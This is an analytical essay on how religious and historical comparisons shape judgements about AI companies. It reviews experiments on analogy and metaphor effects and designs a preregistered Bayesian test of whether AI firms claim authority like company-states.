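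Moynihan draws on an older dispute about the modern idea of progress. In 1949 the German philosopher Karl Löwith argued that the idea was illegitimate because it was Christian belief about the end of history in disguise. Hans Blumenberg replied in 1964 that the idea was sound. He argued that it arose because the end kept failing to arrive, which let people see history as their own work. But Christianity had taught them to expect an answer to the question of history's purpose, and he thought they asked too much of progress when they came to demand one from it.

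Moynihan applies this to AI by separating the parts of the belief. He thinks the risks are real and that their resemblance to religious ideas is no reason to dismiss them. But he suspects that the hope that aligned AI will give history a perfect final state is left over from religion. Separating the parts is more useful to a government than judging the whole belief, because it shows where to ask for more evidence. It also identifies the part with the most dangerous implications for power, since someone who thinks a perfect answer is within reach has a reason to impose it quickly and permanently, without much debate.

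He also distinguishes apocalypse from extinction. In an apocalypse, a moral order triumphs at the end of history. After extinction, the universe carries on with nobody left to care about right and wrong.

Surveys suggest that how people respond to the prospect of the world ending varies with what they think will cause it. For *End of world beliefs are common, diverse*, the psychologist Matthew Billet and colleagues surveyed 1,409 Americans, about a third of whom expected the world to end in their lifetime. Those who thought humans would cause the end saw global threats as more serious. Those who expected a divine cause gave less support to extreme preventive measures, which included martial law (Petrova 2026, *Apocalyptic views are surprisingly common among Americans*). The survey cannot show that the beliefs caused the responses. Still, it suggests that people who fear a man-made catastrophe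 are unlikely to wait for it passively. A more realistic concern is that they will accept drastic powers to prevent it, because people who thought the end was near were more willing to support extreme measures.

### A checklist that fits a football club

A list of religious parallels needs a negative control, a case it should not fit. On the podcast Clearer Thinking, host Spencer Greenberg guesses that people associate five to ten traits with cults and start to call a group "cult-y" when it has three or four of them. If many ordinary groups also have three or four, we learn little from the label.

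The table applies a six-item checklist to AI safety advocates, AI accelerationists and two control groups. The controls are supporters of Tottenham Hotspur, a London football club, and the physicists around Leo Szilard who warned of an atomic bomb in 1939. "Yes" counts as 1 and "partly" as ½.

Much of the material on acceleration comes from The Economist's *The Singularity is Nigh!*, which calls Andreessen's "Techno-Optimist Manifesto" a creed. The entry on heresy in AI safety refers to Roko's Basilisk, a thought experiment in which a future AI tortures everyone who failed to help create it. The MIT Press Reader's *Silicon Valley’s Obsession With AI Looks a Lot Like Religion* calls this scenario "AI hell" and reports that Yudkowsky banned discussion of it on LessWrong.

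| Item | AI safety | AI acceleration | Physicists in 1939 | Tottenham supporters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Founding texts | Yes: Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* and Yudkowsky's essays | Yes: the manifesto | Partly: the first papers on nuclear fission, and a 1914 novel about atomic bombs that Szilard had read | Partly: a former captain's saying that the game is about glory |
| Prophecy | Yes: AI may end humanity | Yes: a coming "technocapital singularity" | Yes: one bomb could destroy a port | Yes: the club wins trophies when the year ends in one |
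| Salvation | Yes: safe AI could end disease and even death | Yes: technology will bring abundance | Yes: Szilard hoped atomic energy would let people leave the solar system | No |
| Revered figures | Yes: Yudkowsky and Bostrom | Yes: the manifesto lists "patron saints" | Yes: Einstein, who signed the warning to President Roosevelt | Yes: Bill Nicholson, manager of the 1961 champions |
| Heresy | Partly: one banned topic, but constant open argument | Yes: slowing AI is tantamount to "murder" | Partly: Szilard pressed colleagues to keep their results secret | Yes: fans called Sol Campbell "Judas" for joining Arsenal |
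| Ritual | Yes: pledges and regular meetings | Partly: "we believe" appears 113 times in the manifesto | No | Yes: songs at every match, one adapted from a hymn about the Last Judgement |
| Score | 5½ | 5½ | 4 | 4½ |

All four groups score at least 4 out of 6. The football supporters are there to test whether the checklist detects religion, and their score suggests that it mainly detects people who care about something together. The physicists' case tests whether a high score is a sign of error. They were right that a bomb was possible, and the United States exploded one within six years. They also feared that Germany would get there first, but the German programme never came close to building one. The checklist cannot distinguish the correct belief from the mistaken fear, because the same people held both.

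Such a score is weak evidence that a group's central belief is false. Suppose someone starts with a 50 per cent probability that the belief is false. Suppose also that 90 per cent of groups with false beliefs would score 4 or more, and so would 80 per cent of groups with true ones. Learning that a group scored 4 or more then raises the probability of falsehood to 0.45/(0.45 + 0.40), or about 53 per cent. If the two percentages were equal, the probability would stay at 50 per cent.

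The scoring is open to dispute. Szilard's hopes for space travel were hardly typical of physicists, so a stricter judge would remove that point and lower their score to 3. A better checklist would also include whether members change their minds when a prediction fails. Tottenham won nothing in 2001, 2011 or 2021, but supporters kept coming because their loyalty had never depended on the prophecy. The physicists' case depended on evidence, and laboratories in several countries confirmed nuclear fission within weeks of the first report.

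### Loyalty, dissent and splits

The comparison with religion is more useful for studying how organisations treat their members. In *Why Are There So Many Rationalist Cults?* (2025), Brennan, a member of the rationalist community, draws on interviews with ten people who had links to troubled groups on its edges. One was Leverage Research, whose researchers lived together and relied on it for work, housing, friendship and therapy. Its teams kept their research secret even from one another, so the healthier teams could not act as a check on the rest. It eventually broke into factions that fought each other with occult rituals. In another group, when a follower objected to the leader's behaviour, the leader consulted several other people and sent the one who agreed with him to talk to the objector.

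Most of the interviewees blamed the groups' beliefs, but beliefs cannot be the whole explanation. At Benton House, a shared home for young rationalists, a depressed and unemployed member also thought that humanity's future depended on the work, yet learned to program there and recovered. Brennan found that groups did better when they worked towards something with an outside measure of success, and worse when they spent hours analysing one another's psychology. This finding is more convincing because Brennan included groups that turned out well. But ten interviews cannot show how common such problems are, and one interviewee suspected that rationalists are no more dysfunctional than anyone else.

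These findings suggest asking whether an employee who objects can leave an AI company without losing friends and housing as well as a salary, and whether anyone outside a team can see its work. AI companies do have an outside measure of success, because customers stop paying for models that don't work, but sales are little evidence of whether a model is safe.

Public dissent can also reveal what a company does not say. *Yes They Want to Kill Us* (Solnit, 2026) quotes the resignation statement of Jacob Coxon, who left Anthropic in September 2026 after three years of research there and at OpenAI. Coxon wrote that many executives and senior researchers choose sensible-sounding words for the press but "express fear privately". Some people suspected a publicity stunt.

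People's actions are a better guide to their sincerity than their words. Uehiro Oxford Institute's *Dreaming of the end of the world* (2024) cites a 2012 poll in which one in seven people worldwide said that the end was near, although few seem to have worried about it. Coxon gave up a job at a leading AI company, which is stronger evidence of sincerity, though sincere people can be wrong. If Coxon's account is accurate, regulators who rely on public statements are missing something that the companies' leaders believe.

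Religious history also shows that people who agree on nearly everything often split. Anthropic's founders left OpenAI because they thought it took safety too lightly. Brennan told Religion News Service about parties where half the guests think the other half are driving humanity to extinction, and said that Lutherans most hate "a different kind of Lutheran". Shared beliefs therefore do not make AI companies a single bloc, and may make their rivalries more bitter.

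Torres goes further and treats the dispute between AI safety advocates and accelerationists as one between closely related movements. Brennan thinks this hides an important disagreement. Andreessen expects AI to change the world about as much as the internet did, while many safety advocates think it could kill everyone. Brennan's distinction matters more for policy than the two sides' shared hope of colonising space, because legislators may have to choose between their demands. Some safety advocates want to stop the development of superintelligence, while accelerationists want few rules or none.

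## How comparisons distort judgement, and how much

Words such as "priesthood" and "cult" matter to policy only if they change what people conclude, and they might just express conclusions people had already reached. Psychologists have tested this by giving people the same facts with different comparisons. Most of the effects they found are small, and some disappeared when other researchers repeated the experiments.

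### Resemblances that should make no difference

Gilovich (1981), in *Seeing the past in the present*, tested whether a resemblance can distort a judgement it has no bearing on. He asked 14 sportswriters and 18 college football coaches to rate imaginary college players. They gave higher ratings to players whose descriptions included an irrelevant comparison with a professional in the same position.

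He then asked 42 political science students how the United States should respond to an imaginary crisis in which an aggressive country threatened a small neighbour. In one version, refugees fled in boxcars and officials met in Winston Churchill Hall. In another, refugees fled in small boats and the hall was named after Dean Rusk, secretary of state during the Vietnam War. These details had no bearing on whether sending troops was wise, but students who read the version that echoed the Second World War favoured stronger intervention.

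The experiment shows that such an effect is possible, but it had too few students to measure the effect well. The equivalent for AI would be an article that described a company's researchers as "cloistered" and made readers more likely to favor breaking up the company.

### Versailles, Munich and Iran

Ghilani and colleagues used real events and larger samples. In two of their four experiments, with 132 Belgian students and 392 British adults, people read that either harshness at Versailles or appeasement at Munich had led to the Second World War. They then read an invented news article in which the United States had been either uncompromising or conciliatory in nuclear talks with Iran, and divided 100 per cent among three things Iran might do within five years, including using nuclear energy peacefully and using it for weapons. If the lessons carried over, people who had read about Munich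 would expect worse results from conciliation, and those who had read about Versailles would expect worse results from a hard line.

The predicted pattern did not appear on average. It appeared only among people who said they knew little about the news and Iran's nuclear programme, and even among them it was weak in the British sample.

The other two experiments used different historical events. In one, 361 people read either that American strikes on al-Qaeda in 1998 had provoked the attacks of 11 September 2001 or that they had prevented something worse. Ghilani and colleagues report that those who read the first version expected less from Italy's part in the campaign against Islamic State. However, their table of unadjusted averages shows the reverse, perhaps because someone switched the labels. The last experiment, with 397 people, used Kosovo's independence referendum as an analogy for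 Catalonia's and found no effect.

Pooling the four experiments gives an effect of d = −0.08, where *d* is the difference between two groups' averages divided by the standard deviation (a measure of how much individuals vary). The minus sign means that people expected a worse outcome when the present policy matched the one blamed in the history they had read. The middle column of the table expresses the effect in points on the Iran question, where answers ran from −100 (certain military use) to +100 (certain civilian use) with a standard deviation of about 40. The last column gives the chance that a random person whose lesson matched the policy is more pessimistic than one whose lesson did not, so 50 per cent would mean no effect.

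| Knowledge of current events | Pooled effect (d) | Shift on the Iran scale | Chance of being more pessimistic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | −0.08 | About 3 points down | 52 per cent |
| One standard deviation below average | −0.24 | About 10 points down | 57 per cent |
| One standard deviation above average | +0.06 | About 2 points up | 48 per cent |

A 10-point shift equals moving 5 percentage points of probability from peaceful to military use. Few people would notice such a change in their own opinion.

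The overall effect could also be zero. As a rule of thumb, an experiment comparing two groups needs about 16/d² people in each to have a good chance of detecting an effect of size d. For d = 0.08 that is 2,500 per group, but the four experiments had 1,282 people in total. The result for less knowledgeable people is firmer, but its margin of error just reaches zero if the true effect varies between experiments. The lessons also didn't change other answers, such as whether people thought an Iranian bomb was inevitable.

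Analogies may influence people more when a leader uses them openly. *Historical Analogies and Public Support for Foreign Policy Action*, which reports the most comprehensive set of experiments so far, finds that analogies raise the American public's confidence in leaders' foreign policy decisions. The Strategist's *Another Munich crisis?* cites a study in which appeals to history shifted opinion on a foreign policy by about 7 per cent. These findings are compatible with those of Ghilani and colleagues, because a leader who cites Munich also tells the audience what to conclude, and may simply sound well informed.

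### Crime as a beast or a virus

A metaphor gives readers less to reason with than a historical lesson does, yet the best-known experiments on metaphor found larger effects. In *Metaphors We Think With*, Thibodeau and Boroditsky (2011) gave 485 students a short report on crime in an invented city. One version described crime as a wild beast preying on the city and the other as a virus infecting it, with the same statistics in both. Among those who read about a beast, 74 per cent proposed enforcement, such as more police and jails. Among those who read about a virus, 56 per cent did, and the rest proposed reforms such as better schools. Changing only one word in a similar report produced nearly the same gap. Most readers said the crime figures had influenced them, and very few named the metaphor.

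In further experiments, seeing "beast" or "virus" in a separate vocabulary exercise made no difference, which suggested that the word had to describe crime to influence readers. The metaphor also had no effect when it came in the last sentence of the report. When it opened the report, 40 per cent of the "beast" readers chose to investigate the police or prisons further, compared with 22 per cent of the "virus" readers. Thibodeau and Boroditsky concluded that a metaphor shapes how people interpret what they read after it.

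Steen, Reijnierse and Burgers (2014), in *When Do Natural Language Metaphors Influence Reasoning?*, repeated the work with a neutral version that called crime a "problem". In four experiments, they found no effect of the metaphor. In the two experiments that recorded opinions beforehand, reading about crime increased support for enforcement whichever word the report used.

In their reply, *Measuring Effects of Metaphor in a Dynamic Opinion Landscape*, Thibodeau and Boroditsky (2015) attributed the conflicting results to the classification of one of the five policies offered to readers, a neighbourhood watch. People had rated it as closer to enforcement in 2011 but closer to reform in 2014. Thibodeau and Boroditsky combined part of the data from Steen and colleagues' largest experiment with data from a new one of their own, counted the neighbourhood watch as reform, and found a small effect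 in the expected direction. When it was counted as enforcement, the "virus" readers had seemed keener on enforcement. They had good reason to reclassify the policy, but a result that changes direction when one answer is reclassified is weak evidence. They therefore ran another experiment that offered only street patrols or school reform.

| Experiment | People | Chose enforcement after "beast" | Chose enforcement after "virus" |
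|---|---|---|---|
| Thibodeau and Boroditsky, 2011, several phrases | 485 | 74 per cent | 56 per cent |
| Thibodeau and Boroditsky, 2011, one word | 253 | 71 per cent | 54 per cent |
| Steen and colleagues, largest experiment | 1,026, a third of them in the neutral group | 53 per cent | 55 per cent |
| Thibodeau and Boroditsky, 2015, combined and recoded | 876 | 34 per cent | 30 per cent |
| Thibodeau and Boroditsky, 2015, two options | 521 | 61 per cent | 53 per cent |

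Even the result of the experiment with two options is uncertain. If its groups were about the same size, the 95 per cent range for the gap between the two metaphor groups runs from roughly −1 to 16 percentage points. In 2011 Thibodeau and Boroditsky reported that the metaphor divided people more than party allegiance did, but in this later experiment Republicans and Democrats differed by 22 points, nearly three times as much as the metaphor groups.

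Christmann and Göhring (2016), in *A German-language replication study analysing the role of figurative speech in reasoning*, tested 115 people and considered the replication a success. But their result was significant only on a one-tailed test, which looks for an effect in one direction, and it was no longer significant when they counted mixed answers the way the original study had. Together, these studies suggest that the metaphor most likely moves opinion by a few percentage points, though it may have no effect.

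### Human-like language about AI

None of those experiments concerned AI. In *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026) tested the common worry that describing AI as if it were a person misleads the public. They analysed answers from 815 people in the United States, 718 of whom read seven or eight pages about language models or recommendation systems, written with or without human-like wording. For example, the human-like version said that nobody understands how language models "think and make the decisions they do", while the other referred to "the mechanisms behind them".

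People answered questions before and after reading about who is responsible when AI causes harm, whether humans could lose control of it, and whether it will replace doctors and teachers. For 12 of the 13 outcomes, the combined results favoured the view that the wording made no difference, and for the other they were inconclusive.

After reading articles warning of catastrophe, the other 97 people thought worse of AI's effect on society and had less confidence in safety testing. A single reading can change people's views of AI, and in this study the content seems to have mattered more than the style. One of the alarming articles compared AI with nuclear weapons, but it also gave arguments, so the effect of the comparison alone is unknown.

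Calling an AI company a priesthood is partly a choice of style and partly a claim about the company, because it implies something about its motives. Researchers could test the comparison's effect directly by giving all readers the same facts about a company that restricts access to its models. Some readers would see its staff called priests, some would see them called pharmacists, and some would see no comparison. The researchers would then ask them how strictly the government should regulate the company.

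### From one reader to a policy

A small average effect can decide a close vote. If 49 per cent of voters support a ban on some use of AI and a comparison persuades another 2 per cent, the ban gains a majority. But small shifts often leave the outcome unchanged. LawAI notes that in the 2011 crime study, most people favoured enforcement even after they read a description of crime as a virus.

Effects could also build up over time. Someone who starts by reading about prisons will learn more facts about prisons, and may then find enforcement more natural. Hou and colleagues suggest that repeated exposure to human-like language might have effects that one session cannot reveal, though they did not test this. Public debate can weaken an effect, however, because opponents reply with their own comparisons.

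Policy often depends on a few people, too few for their errors to average out. One judge may have to decide whether an image generator is more like a collage tool or an art inspector. LawAI also points to proposals for an international AI body, which some people model on the International Atomic Energy Agency and others on CERN, the European physics laboratory. A body modelled on the agency would inspect other people's work, while one modelled on CERN would do research itself. An official who starts from one model may never draw up a plan based on the other.

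In the early 1950s, Soviet campaigners denounced cybernetics, the study of control in machines and living things, as a "bourgeois pseudoscience". Marxist-Leninist philosophers rejected the comparison between humans and machines, and under the influence of this official view, researchers moved away from human-like thinking machines towards managing large systems. Political hostility to American ideas presumably contributed much to this shift, so the case is evidence that analogies can matter in government, but it doesn't show how much.

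### The Vietnam decisions of 1965

*Analogies at War* (Khong, 1992) examines how President Lyndon Johnson and a small group of advisers used analogies when deciding what to do in Vietnam in 1965. Johnson could have withdrawn, continued as before or attacked the North with far greater force. He chose gradually increasing bombing and then a large deployment of ground troops, without calling up the reserves. Khong argues that analogies helped the group choose among these options as well as defend the choice. In his account, they used analogies to define the problem, judge what was at stake and estimate whether each option would work.

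Munich suggested that giving way to aggression would lead to a larger war, which was a reason to intervene in Vietnam but didn't indicate how. Korea suggested that intervention could succeed if it stayed limited, because China had entered the Korean War in 1950 as American-led forces approached its border. Dien Bien Phu, where Vietnamese forces defeated the French in 1954, suggested that the United States might lose. George Ball, the under secretary of state, pressed this last comparison, but his colleagues rejected it. In Khong's account, the Korean analogy explains why Johnson preferred a limited war to both withdrawal and a heavier attack.

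Khong's evidence comes from government records and interviews, which show officials using these comparisons in private as well as in speeches. Sceptics reply that officials decide for other reasons, such as containing communism or avoiding blame at home, and then choose a comparison to justify the decision. The private use of comparisons does not refute the sceptics, because advisers also have to persuade one another in private.

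The match between Korea and the option Johnson chose is better evidence that the analogy influenced him, although he had other reasons to fear China. China bordered North Vietnam and had tested an atomic bomb in October 1964. Its actions in Korea were also direct evidence of how the same government might act in Vietnam.

The officials' careers offer some support for Khong. Dean Rusk had been the State Department's head of Far Eastern affairs when the Korean War began, and Ball had worked as a lawyer for the French government during its war in Indochina. Each favoured an analogy to a war he had dealt with long before 1965, which is hard to explain if officials chose their analogies only to suit the decision. But their experience might have shaped their views directly, and the analogies might only have expressed those views. On balance, Korea probably had more influence on how Johnson fought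 the war than on his decision to fight it.

In the Iran experiments, people who knew more about current events relied less on the lesson, but Johnson's advisers relied on analogies even though they knew a great deal about Vietnam. Ghilani and colleagues suggest that very knowledgeable people might rely on analogies as much as uninformed people do, but they found no sign of this in their data.

Even someone who knows a past event well can misjudge whether a present case resembles it. According to The Strategist, few people who mention Munich know it in detail. Anthony Eden was an exception, having resigned as British foreign secretary in 1938 in a dispute over appeasing Mussolini. As prime minister in 1956, he saw Egypt's president, Gamal Abdel Nasser, as another such dictator and sent troops to seize the Suez Canal, then had to withdraw them under American pressure.

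### The safeguards of Neustadt and May

Richard Neustadt and Ernest May, who taught officials at Harvard how to use history, proposed a routine for such decisions in *Thinking in Time* (1986). Officials first sort what they believe about the present situation into what is known, what is unclear and what they presume. When someone suggests a past case, they list how it resembles the present and how it differs.

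One of their examples is the swine flu scare of 1976. A soldier at an American army base died of the disease, and health officials feared a repeat of the 1918 pandemic. Officials knew the virus had spread on the base, but not whether it would spread elsewhere. Many people assumed it would be as deadly as the 1918 virus. The government vaccinated more than 40 million people, but the pandemic never came, and officials halted the programme after some of those vaccinated developed a paralysing illness.

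The table applies the routine to the claim that the American government will have to rescue a failing AI company, as Parliament rescued the East India Company in 1773.

| Step | Entries |
|---|---|
| Known | The government supports the building of data centres and buys AI from several companies |
| Unclear | How much debt the companies could carry if their revenue fell, and how quickly every agency could change supplier |
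| Presumed | A bankrupt company's models and data centres would stop working |
| Likenesses | The government values the company's work, and a collapse would hurt its lenders |
| Differences | Parliament had no other company to turn to, while a rival could buy an AI company's data centres and hire its staff |

The claim rests mostly on assumption. A bankruptcy court can keep a business running or sell it, so the failure of one company need not force a rescue. The argument would be stronger if several AI companies failed at once, because there would be fewer buyers. In that case, the 2008 banking crisis would be a closer comparison than the East India Company.

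No experiment seems to have tested the whole routine. The closest evidence is from *Multiple Explanation*, in which Hirt and Markman (1995) asked people to explain why one or two imagined outcomes might happen and then to judge how likely they were. Explaining a single outcome tends to make it seem more probable. Considering a plausible alternative reduced this bias, even when the alternative was not the direct opposite. This supports explaining how the story could end differently, but it is weaker evidence for listing similarities and differences. Green and Armstrong's forecasters made such lists, but only as one of several steps, so their better results do not show that the lists helped.

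Listing only the similarities between two cases could make judgement worse, because each one is another reason to believe the comparison. The students in Spellman and Holyoak's study built coherent mappings even from selective histories, so it is safer to list the differences first.

The crime experiments suggest another precaution. The metaphor had no effect when it came after the facts, so an official could ask for a plain description of the AI problem before hearing what it resembles. The evidence is one small experiment about crime, but the precaution takes almost no effort.

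## Writing a test that the comparison could fail

Listing differences and hearing the facts first make a comparison less likely to mislead, but neither shows whether it is right. Testing the comparison requires saying in advance what would count against it. Otherwise almost anything AI companies do can seem to confirm that they are a new Church or a new East India Company.

### The procedure

The steps below use the claim that AI companies are becoming company-states as an example.

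1. *State the mechanism and its scope conditions.* A company that a government depends on has to keep negotiating over who decides what, and it comes to treat its authority as its own right instead of something the state lent it. The scope condition is that the government cannot easily replace the company.
2. *Name a rival comparison.* An AI company may be an ordinary supplier, like a maker of aircraft engines, which bargains hard over terms but claims no authority beyond its own products.
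3. *Find where the predictions differ.* Both comparisons lead us to expect quarrels over contracts. Only the company-state comparison gives a reason to expect companies to claim authority over people who are not their customers.
4. *Fix the indicator, threshold, closing date and judge.* The judge should be someone with no stake in the result.
5. *Register the plan.* A public archive that records the date and preserves the original text will do.
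6. *Score the result on the closing date and publish it*, whichever way it goes.

A test of the comparison needs a specific rival, because asking only whether the comparison is true or false leaves the alternative too vague. *Explicit Bayesian Analysis for Process Tracing* (Fairfield and Charman, 2017) shows why with the example of a murder suspect whose glove turns up at the scene. The glove is weak evidence if the only other suspect is a bitter ex-spouse who could have planted it, but strong evidence if the only other suspect is a stranger who had no way of getting it. We can't say how likely the glove would be if the suspect were innocent without knowing who else might have done it. "Not a company-state" is as vague as "innocent", because it covers an ordinary supplier, a regulated utility and an arm of the government.

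### Why the fact that inspired a comparison cannot test it

Suppose a stranger shuffles a pack of cards and you draw the six of spades. The chance of drawing that card is 1 in 52 with a fair pack and 1 with a trick pack that forces the six of spades, so the draw is 52 times as likely with the trick pack. But before the draw you had no reason to suspect the six of spades more than any other card, so the theory that the pack forces it deserves only 1/52 of the probability you gave to a trick pack in general. The two factors cancel, and the draw is no evidence of a trick. *The Bayesian Foundations of Iterative Research in Qualitative Social Science* (Fairfield and Charman, 2018) adapts this example from the astrophysicist Bill Jefferys.

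If you put the card back, the stranger reshuffles and you draw the six of spades again, the second draw favours the trick by 52 to 1, because this time you had the theory before you drew the card.

Historical comparisons work in the same way. A writer who has just read about a quarrel between a government and a company can search thousands of past institutions for a similar one, and the match will be good because the writer went looking for it. Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon resembles the investiture contest, the East India Company's struggles with Parliament, and an ordinary disagreement between a customer and a contractor. If all three comparisons made such a dispute equally likely, the dispute doesn't change their relative probabilities. Some of its details fit the contractor comparison better, but anyone who now prefers another comparison already knows those details and can allow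 for them.

Fairfield and Charman would accept the point about the cards but not the need for registration. They argue that evidence has the same weight whether a researcher found it before or after thinking of the hypothesis. One of their examples is the political scientist Marcus Kurtz's work on why Peru never developed an effective state. Two possible explanations are mineral wealth, which made taxes unnecessary, and a lack of wars. Kurtz instead attributes it to landowners, who depended on semi-servile labour and feared that a stronger central state would leave them more exposed to local revolts. When Chile invaded in the 1880s, Peruvian landowners collaborated with the occupiers because the general resisting them relied on armed peasants. Their collaboration would be very surprising if minerals or a lack of wars were the cause. It therefore supports Kurtz's hypothesis, even if it also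 gave him the idea.

Fairfield and Charman are right about the principle, but it is hard to apply to comparisons with AI. They show in an appendix that information already in the background adds nothing when it is counted again as evidence. Someone who finds the company-state comparison plausible because of the Pentagon dispute therefore can't also use the dispute as evidence for it. The comparison also needs a penalty for having been chosen to fit. We know the penalty in the card example because a pack has 52 cards, but nobody knows how many institutions a writer might have picked. If the writer makes a prediction in advance, there is no need to guess the size of the penalty.

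### Hoop tests and smoking-gun tests

In *process tracing*, political scientists use evidence from within a single case to decide between explanations of it. Stephen Van Evera sorted the tests they use by how much we learn when an explanation passes and when it fails, and David Collier and Andrew Bennett developed the scheme further.

A true hypothesis should pass a *hoop test*. For example, a murderer must have been in town on the day of the murder, so an alibi clears a suspect, but being in town is weak evidence of guilt because thousands of innocent people were there too. A false hypothesis would rarely pass a *smoking-gun test*. Someone holding a smoking gun over the body is probably guilty, but a suspect seen without one may be guilty too, because most murderers put the gun away before anyone sees them. Van Evera's scheme also includes rare tests that are decisive both ways and common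 tests that settle little either way.

Here is one of each for the company-state comparison, applied to the public documents of five leading AI companies:

- *Hoop test:* in at least one company, claims to authority in its own right make up a larger share of its claims in 2028 than in 2026, by at least five percentage points.
- *Smoking-gun test:* by the end of 2028, at least one company states that it, and not any government, has the right to make a decision that binds people who are not its customers.

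Suppose that before the test we give the company-state comparison a probability of 0.40 and the ordinary-supplier comparison the other 0.60. These figures are only illustrative. A real prior might start from how often the outcome occurred in a list of past cases. We also have to estimate how likely each comparison makes each result. Bayes' rule then gives the new probability:

P(company-state | result) = (0.40 × chance of the result if company-state) / (0.40 × chance of the result if company-state + 0.60 × chance of the result if supplier)

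For the hoop test, suppose the chance of passing is 0.95 if the companies are becoming company-states and 0.60 if they are ordinary suppliers. With a prior of 0.40 that they are becoming company-states, passing raises that probability to 0.38/(0.38 + 0.36), or 0.51. The corresponding chances of failing are 0.05 and 0.40, so failing lowers it to 0.02/(0.02 + 0.24), or 0.08.

For the smoking-gun test, suppose the hypothesis starts with a probability of 0.40, and the chance of passing is 0.30 if it is true and 0.03 if it is false. Passing raises the probability to 0.12/(0.12 + 0.018), or 0.87, and failing lowers it to 0.28/(0.28 + 0.582), or 0.32.

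The figure for ordinary suppliers is as high as 0.60 because the test covers five companies and only one has to pass. If each supplier has a 17 per cent chance of a five-point rise through luck, new lawyers or a new chief executive, the chance that at least one has such a rise is 1 − 0.83^5, or about 0.61. If the companies are becoming company-states and each has a 45 per cent chance, the result is 1 − 0.55^5, or 0.95. Both calculations assume that the companies write their documents independently. If they copy one another, both chances are lower.

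Fairfield and Charman see no need for named types of test, because evidence varies by degree. They prefer to measure its strength by the likelihood ratio, the chance of the result under one hypothesis divided by its chance under the other. They put the ratio on the decibel scale used for sound, as 10 × log10(ratio), so that they can add the strengths of separate pieces of evidence. Passing the smoking-gun test above gives a ratio of 10, or 10 decibels, and failing the hoop test gives a ratio of 0.125, or −9 decibels. They suggest calling evidence decisive at about 30 decibels, a ratio of 1,000. Bennett's own illustration of a smoking gun, with chances of 0.20 and 0.05, reaches only 6 decibels.

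By that standard, neither test here is decisive. The names are still useful in designing a test, as a reminder to consider separately what passing and failing would show. A critic who wants to eliminate a weak comparison needs a hoop test, while a supporter who wants to convince sceptics needs a smoking-gun test.

### When the guesses are wrong

Nobody can look up the chance that an ordinary supplier would claim to overrule a government, so the table shows how the answers change with different guesses, starting from 0.40 each time.

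| Test | Chance of passing if company-state | Chance of passing if supplier | Probability after passing | Probability after failing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hoop, as above | 0.95 | 0.60 | 0.51 | 0.08 |
| Hoop, true hypothesis fails more often | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.47 | 0.25 |
| Hoop, suppliers pass more often | 0.95 | 0.85 | 0.43 | 0.18 |
| Smoking gun, as above | 0.30 | 0.03 | 0.87 | 0.32 |
| Smoking gun, company-states keep quieter | 0.15 | 0.03 | 0.77 | 0.37 |
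| Smoking gun, suppliers boast more often | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.67 | 0.34 |

The small chances matter most and are the hardest to guess. Raising the chance that a supplier passes the smoking-gun test from 0.03 to 0.10 more than doubles the remaining doubt after a pass, from 0.13 to 0.33. Checking how often drug companies, banks and telephone companies have made such claims could improve the guess. If 2 out of 40 had done so over a similar period, 0.05 would be a better figure than 0.03.

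The result also depends on the prior. After a pass on the smoking-gun test, a sceptic who started at 0.10 would reach 0.53, and an enthusiast who started at 0.70 would reach 0.96. Both would be much more confident than before, but they would still disagree. Fairfield and Charman therefore suggest trying several priors, or reporting only the likelihood ratios and letting readers supply their own priors.

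### A full test: claims of authority up to 2028

The two tests above need documents, definitions and people to apply them. The design borrows Srivastava's distinction between delegated authority and a company's own right. She coded the East India Company's minutes herself and developed the categories as she read, which is a good way to discover a pattern but not to test whether it recurs.

The sample is the five companies with the highest-ranked models on a named public ranking at the end of 2026. For each company, researchers collect model constitutions, usage policies, safety frameworks, court filings and submissions to governments published from 1 January 2026 to 31 December 2028. The 2026 documents are the baseline. Researchers identify every passage about who is entitled to decide something, and coders put each passage in one of four categories.

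| Category | What the company claims | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Delegated | A law, government or public body gave it the authority | Invented: "Congress has authorised us to certify other developers' models" |
| Owner's right | It may decide about its own products, staff and contracts | Anthropic's constitution is the "final authority on our vision for Claude" |
| Own right over others | It may decide for people who are not its customers, or overrule a public body, without relying on law or consent | Invented: "No government is competent to decide when the world is ready, so the duty is ours" |
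| Deferral | Someone else should decide | Dario Amodei's statement that military decisions belong to the Pentagon |

A company that sues a government for breaking the law is relying on the law, so its filings do not count as claims to authority of its own. If they did, every lawsuit would support the comparison between companies and states.

Coders need whole paragraphs to classify a claim correctly. For example, Askell and Carlsmith write in *Claude's Constitution* that when those instructing Claude disagree about safety, Anthropic's "legitimate decision-making processes get the final say". Read alone, this could be mistaken for a claim to authority in its own right. But the same paragraph accepts that government regulation can influence those processes and that Anthropic must comply with it. The claim also concerns only Anthropic's own product, so it belongs under owner's right.

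Researchers also need to save exact copies of the constitution. Anthropic's *Claude's new constitution* (2026) announced the text on 22 January 2026, and the text says it will probably change in important ways. The web page and the PDF, Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution*, already differ by a word in one sentence, which is trivial, but later differences may matter.

Anthropic wrote the constitution only for its general-access models. *Corporations Constituting Intelligence*, an essay in the California Law Review's online edition, concludes that the constitution does not govern the military versions, a slightly stronger claim than Anthropic's own. Either way, a study of constitutions alone would miss the customers with whom a dispute over authority is most likely, so the sample includes court filings and submissions to governments.

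Two people code every passage separately, without knowing the hypothesis, the company or the year. Before they start, someone else replaces names such as "Claude" with "the model", adds passages from drug companies and defence contractors as a negative control, and shuffles all the passages. The blinding will be imperfect, because a coder who follows the news may recognise a famous sentence. If AI models help with the coding, none should come from a company in the sample.

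**Agreement.** Simple percentages exaggerate how well coders agree when one category is very common. Suppose each coder puts 90 per cent of passages under owner's right and 10 per cent in one other category. Even if they did this at random, they would agree on 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1, or 82 per cent. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

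If the coders actually agree on 90 per cent of passages, kappa is 0.08/0.18, or 0.44. This test requires at least 0.70, which in the example means agreeing on about 95 per cent. Researchers should try the categories on 100 passages from early 2026 and rewrite the categories if agreement is too low, but only before registering the plan. If kappa falls below 0.70 in the final coding, the test has no result and the probability stays at 0.40. A third person, named in the plan, settles the remaining disagreements.

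A company that passes the smoking-gun test by openly claiming to overrule governments is also making the kind of claim that the hoop test counts. Under the plan, any pass on the smoking-gun test therefore counts as a pass on both, which leaves three possible results.

| Result | Chance if company-state | Chance if supplier | New probability of company-state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passes both | 0.30 | 0.03 | 0.87 |
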